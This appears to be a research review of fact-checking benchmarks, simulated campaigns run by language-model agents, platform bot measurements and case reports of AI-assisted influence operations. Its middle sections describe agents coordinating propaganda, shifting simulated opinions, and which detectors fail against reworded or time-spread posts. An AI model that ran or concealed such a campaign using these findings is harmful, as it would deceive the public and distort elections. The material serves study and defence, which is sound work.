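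Many of the flagged claims were new but could be checked against older facts. One was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. A model could refute it using the facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

When the models could search the web, their macro-F1 was 2 to 11 points higher on flagged claims than on the rest. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best on the flagged claims, but GPT-5.2 did best on the others. The difference may not all be inflation, since combining known facts to reject a new claim is a useful skill in a fact-checker. But a high score on flagged claims is weak evidence of how the same model would handle breaking news.

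Newer benchmarks have reduced this problem but not removed it. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition used claims from 2024, but the training data of Qwen3, the most widely used model in the competition, probably ran up to March 2025. *VeriTaS* (2026) describes a benchmark that covers claims with images and videos and regularly adds new claims. He et al. found less contamination in recent claims than in AVeriTeC for every model, but their results show that using recent claims is not enough, so researchers also have to test what each model has already learned in training.

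### Counter-evidence that did not exist

The hardest problem to fix is that there may be no published evidence that directly refutes a false claim. In 2020 a rumour spread that COVID-19 vaccines could require the killing of half a million sharks. Reliable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had any reason to publish an article saying that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by tracing it to the mistaken assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance found in shark livers.

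Glockner and colleagues examined how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or misleading claims:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 (27%) |
| Showing that the claimant's reasoning or source did not support it | 35 (47%) |
| Tracing it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 (19%) |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 (7%) |
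| Relying entirely on experts | 1 (1%) |

A system that only searches for contradictions could in principle refute about a quarter of these claims. For the second and third groups, which make up two-thirds of the total, it would need information about the claim's origin, which the text often does not reveal. The shark rumour does not mention squalene, so a search based on its wording may never lead to the mistaken assumption. The sample is small and comes from two American sites, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

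AVeriTeC partly fixes this by recording who made each claim, when and where, which gives a system a starting point for tracing it. Annotators could also write questions about the claimant's reasons. But the developers kept a claim only if two people reached the same verdict from the evidence, and the competitions supplied documents known to contain that evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) notes that FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks provide clean and complete evidence. Adding newer claims, as VeriTaS does, makes memory less useful but does not test how a system performs when the evidence is missing.

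Timing can cause the same difficulty for a claim about official statistics. Suppose the Eastport accounts posted their claim in February 2026 and the police published the 2025 figures in April. In February, even a perfect search would have found only the 20% fall, and "supported" would have been a reasonable verdict. A journalist, however, could have phoned the police and asked for the new figures.

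## Simulations of campaigns run by language-model agents

Campaigns run by language-model agents are so new that researchers have few labelled examples for testing detectors. A simulated campaign comes with complete labels, and researchers can rerun it with one variable changed.

### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of campaigns run by AI agents with little human oversight. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents can also work across platforms.

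Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the limits that human labour places on influence campaigns. People ran the Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. With AI, one operator could run thousands of personas that tailor their messages to each community and keep whatever wording gets the best response. People take cues from what others seem to believe, so many apparently independent voices could create a false impression of consensus. Schroeder and colleagues also foresee automated harassment of critics, and large numbers of web pages meant to end up in the training data of other language models.

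The evidence they cite supports parts of this argument. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory studies. The Pravda network of websites already publishes duplicate articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit, apparently for web crawlers to collect. The wider harms to democracy are forecasts, which the researchers describe as "conditional claims". The Russian example can be used against the argument as well as for it. If the operation achieved little because it mostly reached a small group of users, cheaper and better posts would not be enough to make the next one succeed.

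A follow-up in October 2026 was more cautious. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They divide the use of AI in campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary posts.
2. People direct many AI personas, each with its own identity.
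3. Agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
4. Agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals.

They call the fourth level speculative and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. Real networks have already used language models to write posts, but that alone does not make them swarms. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024), for example, links 1,140 Twitter accounts to ChatGPT.

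### Agents that share a goal

Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of them opposed the campaign's views. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran ten simulations under each of three conditions:

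- **Shared goal.** The campaign agents did not know who else was working for the candidate.
- **Known teammates.** They also received one another's names.
- **Strategy sessions.** They knew their teammates and met in private every five rounds. Each agent reviewed the results so far and proposed three ideas, and a separate agent drew up a list of five for the group to follow.

When the campaign agents knew only the goal, 83% of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96% when they knew who their teammates were, though teammates made up only nine of the 49 other agents.

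The table shows three other measures. Density is the fraction of possible links within a group that actually exist, where a link is a comment or a re-share. Text similarity compares the meaning of posts. Re-share similarity compares which posts two agents re-shared, using the cosine measure from the standard method for finding coordinated accounts. The last column gives the scores of ordinary agents in the first condition.

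| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Strategy sessions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Re-share similarity | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaign also spread further as the agents became better organised. Ordinary agents re-shared each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third. They did not comment more, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied.

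Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces almost as much coordination as holding strategy sessions. The density figures support this better than the other two measures do. Knowing teammates accounted for only 0.01 of the 0.05 rise in text similarity and 0.03 of the 0.08 rise in re-share similarity.

It is also unclear how much of the coordination was spontaneous. Orlando and colleagues write that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but in the appendix to an earlier version, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) say that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". Coordination in the second condition may therefore be partly a result of agents following instructions. The first condition is a cleaner test, and its campaign agents still re-shared the same posts far more often than ordinary agents did. However,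 they were all promoting a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start, which could have led them to one another.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's announcement, reports that a larger run with 500 agents gave consistent results. It quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, as saying that such campaigns are "already technically possible". The simulation supports this for writing posts and amplifying teammates, but it does not show that the agents would escape detection. Their re-share similarity was about three times that of ordinary agents, and similarity networks are designed to find this kind of trace.

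### Older detection methods on a simulated botnet

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, used a simulation to test bot detectors. They collected a year of activity by 1,907 real Reddit accounts in six news forums and added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o mini. The bots had to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics while joining ordinary discussions. They imitated the activity levels of real users.

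The researchers trained 11 existing methods on part of this dataset and tested them on the rest. The results therefore show whether the methods can learn to recognise such bots, but not whether a detector trained on older bots would detect them. The table compares the accuracy of three of the methods on this dataset with their accuracy on TwiBot-20.

| Method | TwiBot-20 | Simulated botnet |
|---|---|---|
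| Random forest using account statistics | 85% | 76% |
| Neural network using posts and account statistics | 85% | 68% |
| Graph neural network (BotRGCN) | 87% | 90% |
| Always choosing the larger group | about 56% | about 66% |

The bots' posts contained almost nothing the second method could use to identify them, since it did little better than labelling every account human. The graph network did well, but mainly because of a flaw in the simulation. The human activity dated from before the bots existed, so no human replied to a bot, and a graph network could learn this pattern. When the researchers reversed the direction of some links to imitate human replies to bots, performance at first fell. In samples from three real datasets, links from humans to bots made up 0% to 14.7% of all links.

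### A simulated copy of Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) built a simulation in which ordinary accounts can react to the campaign. It imitates discussion of the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts on Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025. Each of the 100 simulated channels copies the language, posting rhythm and usual sources of a real one, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B writes its posts. Another 20 channels, all linked to states, replay their real messages, which brings news into the simulation.

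Antonakaki and Ioannidis calibrated the simulation on data from March to May and tested it on June to August, which included the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel. The simulated channels had no instruction to react to the war, but their daily number of posts about the conflict rose and fell with the real number. The correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model in which posting increased whenever official sources posted more. But on the first day of the war, the simulated volume slightly more than doubled, while the real volume rose more than tenfold.

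To test detectors, the researchers first planted fictional campaigns of five to 20 channels in the real Telegram data. Each campaign channel also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. The table gives the AUC of five detectors.

| What the detector compares | Where it worked | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Time of posting | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
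| Links | Shared links: 1.00 | No shared links: no useful signal |
| Wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80 |
| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel: 1.00 | One a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Comparing meaning worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For the quieter campaigns, the AUC of 0.87 overstates how useful the detector would be, because campaign channels were rare. In the hardest case, the ten channels ranked most suspicious usually included none from the campaign. To catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, the detector also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones, or roughly 30 channels.

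The rate of these errors varied by type of channel. The detector flagged 30% of the channels the researchers classed as "alternative geopolitics" and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. However, the researchers knew only which channels they had planted. Some of the real channels may also have been coordinating, in which case flagging them was correct.

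Every detector failed when Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns inside the simulation. Comparing meaning had identified reworded campaigns perfectly in the real data, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 in the simulation. This was partly because campaign channels published more cover posts there, but mainly because the ordinary channels were too alike. They all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, and their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. As a result, much of the ordinary discussion resembled a campaign.

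In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels repeated the campaign's stories in their own words after seeing them, and the detector flagged 11 of them as campaign members. This is only weak evidence that such channels are especially likely to be mistaken for campaign members, because the detector flagged more than half of all the ordinary channels.

### Simulated shifts in opinion

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen et al., 2026) tests whether agents can change the balance of opinion in a group. It simulates 200 people by giving language models profiles based on real Reddit users, including each user's starting opinion and how much it had varied in the past. It then adds 80 agents that always argue against the initial majority. The table shows how many simulated people held the agents' position after 50 rounds.

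| Topic and agents' position | Without agents | With agents | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The researchers summarise the effect as 12.5% to 33.2%, but this range excludes feminism, where the agents won over almost nobody. They suggest that a weak consensus is easier to overturn than a strong one, but their figures do not fit this well. The largest majority without agents was the 89% of simulated people who supported capitalism, and it shrank the most.

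In further runs on abortion, five or 20 agents had no detectable effect on 200 people, but 40 did. When 80 agents left after 30 rounds, support for their position was still 5.5 points higher at the end. In a separate test, a single agent among 50 people raised opposition from 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. This shift was much larger than the one 80 agents produced among 200 people on abortion, so the results seem to depend heavily on how the simulation distributes posts.

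*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can run with up to 100,000 agents. It records which posts each simulated person encounters, has a language model assess them, and updates the person's beliefs by a rule fixed in advance. It measures a campaign's effect by comparing the run with a matched run without the campaign. Researchers can trace any shift in beliefs back to particular posts, but the size of the shift depends on the rule they chose, so adding agents would not make the results more realistic. Olejnik and colleagues state that their measure "does not estimate real-world persuasion".

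### What carries over to real platforms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that simulation may be "the only reliable window" into how hostile swarms behave, because defenders cannot see how the agents make decisions. Simulation is also the only method that provides complete labels, which are enough to show that a detector misses some kinds of campaign. For example, a detector that looks only for shared links will miss a campaign that shares none, whether in a simulation or on a real platform.

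Estimating how often a detector would succeed also requires realistic ordinary users, and language models are a poor substitute for them so far. Detection was too easy on the simulated Reddit because the simulated humans never replied to bots, and too hard on the simulated Telegram because all the channels wrote alike. Planting artificial campaigns in real data keeps the background activity real, but the users never saw the planted posts and so could not respond to them.

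Enforcement is usually missing too. The simulated X had no moderation or suspensions, and one in five of its agents worked for the campaign, a higher share than in real operations. On a real platform, an operator may have to get thousands of accounts past sign-up checks and replace those that the platform removes. An agent whose account is removed also loses the followers and reputation it had built up. Removals matter less on Telegram, which moderates little. Real operators also have some advantages that the simulations leave out, such as old accounts with a believable history. The planted Telegram channels had existed for only two weeks.

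Opinion shifts are the simulated results least likely to hold for real people. They show how readily a language model changes its assigned position, whereas real people may be much more stubborn or may never read the posts. Experiments with human participants are a better test, and researchers can run them without releasing bots on a public platform. La Gatta and colleagues did this by using adaptive bots to try to sway real people on a private network.

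## Platform measurements of how far bots spread false content

Researchers also study bots on real platforms, where real people see the posts and decide whether to share them. The drawback is that nobody knows for certain which accounts are bots. These studies measure three different things:

- **Volume** is how much bots post.
- **Reach** is how many people see those posts or pass them on.
- **Persuasion** is whether the posts change what people believe or do.

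A bot with no followers that posts 1,000 links a day adds to the volume of links shared but reaches almost no one. Even if millions of people see a post, it may not persuade any of them.

### Two results from 2018

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared true and false stories on Twitter, using stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. It traced about 126,000 cascades (an original tweet and all its retweets) from 2006 to 2017. False stories spread further and faster than true ones, which took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

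Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether bots explained why false stories spread faster than true ones. According to Digital Trends, they used an early version of Botometer and removed every account that it rated as more likely than not to be a bot. False stories still spread faster. The result was the same with a second detector, with other cut-offs, and after removing every cascade that a bot had started. Bots sped up true and false stories by roughly the same amount, so the researchers concluded that human choices accounted for the gap.

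In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) seemed to find the opposite. They collected every public tweet that linked to articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing false or misleading stories. In a random sample of the accounts that posted these links, Botometer classed 6% as bots at a cut-off of 0.5. The accounts classed as bots posted 31% of the tweets, about seven times as many per account as the others.

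| | Vosoughi and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 126,000 cascades, 2006–2017 | 13.6 million tweets, May 2016 to March 2017 |
| What counted as false | Fact-checkers' verdict on the story | Reputation of the website |
| Question | Do false stories outrun true ones without bots? | How much of the sharing do bots do? |
| Answer | Yes | 31% of tweets |

Both results can be right, because bots can add many shares without being the reason false stories spread more than true ones. Suppose that people share a false story 1,000 times and a true one 600 times, and that bots add 450 shares to the first and 270 to the second. Bots then account for 31% of each story's shares. Removing them cuts the false story from 1,450 shares to 1,000 and the true one from 870 to 600, so the false story still leads by the same ratio.

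Researchers still disagree about how much bots extend the reach of false content. Shao and colleagues point out that bots can amplify a link that a human posted first. Deleting a bot's retweet from the data does not delete the retweets of people who saw the story because of it, so the test by Vosoughi and colleagues could miss some of the bots' influence. Shao and colleagues also found that human sharing of low-credibility articles rose more than proportionally with bot sharing, while human sharing of fact-checkers' articles did not. This is consistent with bots drawing people in, but an appealing story could also attract both bots and people.

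Shao and colleagues' evidence on timing is similarly ambiguous. Among the 1,000 most viral articles, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after an article appeared on Twitter. Bots may have been promoting the articles early, but a website that automatically tweets each new article would produce the same pattern. They did not fully test whether ordinary news sites show this pattern too.

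They also simulated removing accounts from a network of 227,363 users. Removing the most bot-like accounts first greatly reduced the spread of low-credibility links. Removing the most retweeted accounts first reduced it even more, and most of those accounts were probably human. The simulation assumes that people who retweeted a removed account would not have found the same link elsewhere, so it probably overstates how much removing bots would reduce the spread in practice.

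### How the detector changes the answer

Estimates of how common bots are vary widely. Twitter's own figure was about 5% of accounts, while some academic studies suggested up to 15%, according to *Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023). *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) labelled as bots 2.8% of the accounts that shared video links in those discussions. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* used a neural network to estimate that 13.4% of the users in its data were bots.

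The share of posts attributed to bots varies just as much. *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) cites estimates that bots produced about a fifth of the Twitter conversation on the 2016 US election and almost a third of the content on the Brexit referendum. *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* reports that Botometer attributed only 3–4% of Italian tweets about Covid-19 to bots.

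Some of this variation must be real, since bots may be more active in some debates than in others. But the detector can produce differences of this size by itself. If a share b of accounts are bots, the share that a detector flags is:

flagged share = recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)

In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer, the precision and recall at a strict cut-off of 0.76 imply that it caught 20% of bots and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of humans. The table compares these realistic rates with those of a hypothetical looser cut-off that catches 60% of bots and wrongly flags 20% of humans.

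| True share of bots | Flagged at the strict cut-off | Flagged at the looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 15% | 5.1% | 26% |

The cut-off affects the reported share of bots far more here than the actual number of bots does. A study using the strict cut-off could flag 5% of accounts when 15% were bots, while one using the looser cut-off could flag 20% when none were. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of a Chilean referendum, found few bots under strict criteria and notes that its figure may be a lower bound.

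Estimates of volume are also vulnerable to error because wrongly flagging one very active person counts all of that person's posts as bot posts. Shao and colleagues classed 6% of a random sample of 915 accounts as bots, which is only about 55 accounts. If a few of the busiest were human, the true share of tweets from bots could be well below 31%. Shao and colleagues report that their conclusions held at other bot-score cut-offs and that scores did not rise with activity. These checks make the finding more credible, but they do not replace checking the accounts by hand.

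### Verified accounts and prolific humans

An account can also post a lot without being central to a conversation. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) studied tweets by about 880,000 users on France's Yellow Vest protests in 2018 and about 630,000 users on Catalonia's independence referendum in 2017.

The researchers' detector classed about four in ten accounts as unverified bots. It also flagged some accounts that Twitter had verified, including news organisations, journalists and public figures. These verified accounts made up less than 1% of users but received far more retweets per account than the unverified bots. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for each account's number of followers and how often it retweeted others.

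There were so many unverified bots that they produced more posts in total than the verified group and interacted with more people. Their messages also received somewhat more retweets than those of ordinary users. González-Bailón and De Domenico compared each news outlet's popularity on the web with its prominence on Twitter and found no sign that bots caused the differences. Outlets retweeted by many bots had more retweeters of every kind.

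Four in ten is far above most other estimates, so many of these "bots" may have been people. Such errors would make the comparison between bots and ordinary users less clear. They matter less for the main result, because researchers can read an account's verification status directly from Twitter's data. The study covers all posts about the two events, true or false, so it measures the reach of bots in general rather than the reach of false content.

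A few very active people can matter more than bots in spreading false content. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. Only 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. The researchers combined Botometer with manual checks and estimated that at most 7.1% of these "supersharers" were bots, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Three-quarters of a typical supersharer's tweets were retweets, and posting times showed no sign of unusual automation, so the simplest explanation was that people were retweeting manually.

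About 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer. For an average follower, supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available from the accounts that person followed.

In the data that Shao and colleagues collected, by contrast, Botometer classed 33% of the most active spreaders as bots. Part of the difference comes from how Baribi-Bartov and colleagues chose their sample, which they describe in their supplementary materials. They matched voter records to Twitter accounts by full name and location. A bot with an invented name would rarely match a real voter, so this method excludes most bots from the sample. The study shows that ordinary citizens can spread fake news on a large scale without automation, but it cannot show what share of all fake news on Twitter came from bots.

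Prominent accounts also spread false content. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, reports that about 800 verified accounts were responsible for 35% of the daily reshares of vaccine misinformation on Twitter. A policy aimed only at bots would not cover these accounts.

### Whether coordinated accounts are well placed to spread a post

Most studies of coordination only identify the coordinated accounts. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) use tweets from the 2019 UK election to study how much such accounts influenced a cascade.

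Di Marco and colleagues first had to reconstruct who retweeted whom. If Ben retweets a post by Ana, and Cara sees it on Ben's profile and retweets it too, Twitter records both as retweets of Ana. The researchers assumed that each person had retweeted the most recent sharer whom that person followed. This turns a cascade into one or more branching trees.

An account's influence is the number of ordinary users directly below it in the tree. The researchers calculate a score by adding this up for all the coordinated accounts and dividing by the highest total that the same number of accounts could have had in that tree. If two coordinated accounts have a total of four ordinary users directly below them, and the two best positions would have had 40, the score is 0.1. An algorithm finds the best positions by working back from the ends of the branches to the original tweet, keeping the best total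 for each possible number of coordinated accounts.

Di Marco and colleagues applied this to 4,116 cascades with at least 15 accounts. Scores were high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts, and fell to about 0.1 in larger ones. The score describes how well placed the accounts were, so 0.1 does not mean that they made the cascade 10% bigger. Estimating that effect would require knowing how far the post would have spread without them. As in the earlier study of the same election, the coordinated accounts may have been sincere activists.

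State-backed campaigns looked more influential. Di Marco and colleagues used takedown data assembled by Seckin and colleagues to simulate a message spreading from the campaign accounts, with each link in the retweet network having a 30% chance of passing it on. For comparison, they started the message from an equal number of accounts in the densest part of the network. Campaign accounts in the Ecuadorian and Cuban networks and most of the Iranian ones spread the message further than these central accounts did, while those in the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks generally spread it less far.

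These simulations measure potential reach, not how many people saw the real posts. The data may also exaggerate that reach, because the takedown collection covers far more of the campaign accounts' activity than of the control accounts'.

### From exposure to persuasion

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, also looked for changes in opinion. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that had appeared in their timelines. The Russian accounts they tracked were run largely by paid staff, so the study tests a foreign campaign rather than bots.

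Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts on Twitter in the eight months before the election, but this figure doesn't measure how many posts each person saw. In the last month, respondents' timelines contained an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. A small group received most of the Russian posts, and the typical respondent received none. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so many of the posts reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

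Eady and colleagues then compared each person's views early in the campaign with their views just before the election. People with more Russian posts in their timelines did not shift towards Trump's positions, see the candidates as further apart, or become more likely to vote for him. A study can miss an effect because it is too small, but for 17 of 18 measures of opinion, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

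For voting, the best estimate was that support for Trump fell by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. This estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a rise of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points across the whole electorate, compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

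The study did not assign exposure at random, so another factor could have hidden a small effect. Eady and colleagues also leave out Facebook, the hacking of political emails, and any loss of trust in elections caused by news of the campaign itself. Their results are good evidence that Russian posts on Twitter did not change many votes in 2016, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a campaign on another platform or one that reached undecided voters.

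### Machine-written text and images

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also tried to measure how much content is written by software. This differs from the share of posts made by bots, because people can post text from a language model and bots can copy text written by people.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, searched for machine-written text in MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts whose claims fact-checkers had examined. They counted a post as machine-written only if one of two detectors was certain and the other did not rule it out. The share of such posts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. In their sample of posts about the 2024 US election, it rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November.

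Macko and colleagues conclude that machines wrote or altered at least 1.7% of the MultiClaim posts from 2023, because the detectors' precision never fell below 93% in tests. But at least half of the texts in those tests were machine-written. Where such texts are rare, the same detectors would have much lower precision. Rearranging the earlier formula corrects for this:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

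The table applies it with error rates from three of their test sets. Where the detectors' false positive rate exceeds the share they flagged, the estimate is 0%.

| Source of the error rates | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 0% | 1.6% |
| Texts from 29 mixed sources | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Student essays and news articles | 0% | 0% |

The social media test is probably the closest match, and it suggests a figure close to the one Macko and colleagues give. But the level depends on which error rates apply. The increase is more certain, because a constant rate of false alarms would not produce it. The detectors flagged 1.36% of posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only about six posts, so the data do not show that false posts are more likely to be machine-written than true ones.

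In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined 24.7 million tweets about the US election from July to September 2024 and classed 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images as AI-generated. Both detectors had an F1 of 0.96 on test sets in which half of the items were AI-generated, so the text figure has the same weakness as the MultiClaim estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human tweets, most of the 1.4% would be mistakes. Such errors would distort the image figure less because it is much higher, although the image detector was not tested on election memes.

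Only 5.5% of the users who posted text posted any AI-written tweets, and roughly half of those (about 3% of all users who posted text) posted 80% of such tweets. The accounts whose AI content drew the most retweets had higher Botometer scores than other accounts that shared AI content. This suggests some automation, though Botometer can misclassify accounts.

Evidence on reach is mixed. In a study of images from the same election, *The Meme Is the Message* (2024), AI-generated content drew less engagement than other content, while images in a meme format drew more. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports the opposite for AI-generated text, based on nearly a million LinkedIn posts. People who use AI may differ from those who do not, so neither result proves that AI itself changed how far a post travelled. The LinkedIn study also excluded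 posts of fewer than 50 words, a limit that would rule out many tweets, because they are too short for a detector to judge.

These measurements may already be out of date. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors, and that the growth was accelerating. If social media posts have followed even part of the same trend, figures of 1% or 2% from 2023 and 2024 are now too low. However, the estimate does not cover social media posts, and most of the AI text on web pages need not be false.

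### Access to platform data

Most of this research depends on Twitter, which used to let academics collect large numbers of posts for free. The company, now X, ended free access in 2023, and most research budgets can't cover collections of this size under its paid plans, so outsiders would find it difficult to repeat the 2018 studies on today's platform. Because of this change, Chen and colleagues could get Botometer scores only for accounts created before May 2023, which excludes any bot created specially for the 2024 election.

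Facebook and Instagram have become harder for some groups to study too. Researchers and journalists used Meta's tool CrowdTangle to follow public posts until the company closed it in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, shows how many times people viewed a post, which helps measure reach. But researchers have to apply for access and belong to an academic or non-profit institution, which excludes most newsrooms.

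Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It provides two routes:

- **Public data.** Researchers apply to the platform itself for posts and other information that anyone can see. Those at non-profit organisations can qualify as well as academics.
- **Non-public data.** Since October 2025, researchers at recognised research organisations have been able to apply through a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision, which for X and Meta is Ireland. If it approves the project, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

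Both routes are open only to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, so a study of an American election would need to show a European connection. Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

The second route could fill the largest gaps in the evidence. Records of who saw each post would let researchers measure reach directly instead of inferring it from retweets and followers. Login and device records would help them check which accounts were really bots. Measuring persuasion would still require surveys or experiments, because platform records show what people saw and clicked on but not whether they believed it.

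## Case reports on campaigns that were found

Platforms and AI companies hold records that outsiders rarely see, such as logins, payments and the prompts operators typed. When these companies remove a campaign, they often publish a case report, and governments, journalists and non-profit groups publish their own. These reports are the most detailed evidence of what real campaigns do, but they cover only campaigns that somebody caught.

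### What a case report contains

Meta has published reports on influence operations since 2017. In Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, a typical entry names the country a network came from and the audiences it targeted. It also gives the number of accounts and Pages Meta removed, how many followers they had, what the operators spent on advertising and which stories they pushed. An unsigned tally called *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* has extracted such details for 214 operations between 2018 and 2025. It has advertising figures for 156 of them, totalling more than $22.7 million.

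The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic can see what operators asked their models to write, including plans and drafts that were never published. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company cannot follow an operation once the content leaves its platform, and has to rely on public sources and other companies to learn what happened next.

### How investigators find campaigns

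Timing is sometimes the first clue. On 11 September 2025, several apparently unrelated news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, each in a tone suited to a different region. Timing alone would not have proved coordination, because honest newspapers can also run the same agency story at the same moment. The technical evidence was stronger. The operators had registered the sites' domains from France within a ten-week period and hosted them all behind a single deployment, which allowed Anthropic to connect about 70 sites to one Claude account.

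Anthropic traced the network of websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Seventy matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts promoted the articles. The operators often had Claude rewrite one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which is consistent with a business that works for any paying client. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had an interest in the Congolese conflict but could not confirm this. Only 318 of the articles, under 4%, were about the Congo.

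The timing was a sign of coordination, but Anthropic says it found the Claude account through investigations already under way in the region. The table lists all nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. The last column gives Anthropic's rating of each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and is explained below.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
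|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French agency | Continuing regional investigations | 2 |
| About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | Internal detection | 2 |
| Editorial work for Russian state media | Internal detection | Not rated |
| Propaganda planning for three Iranian state bodies | Internal investigation | 3 |
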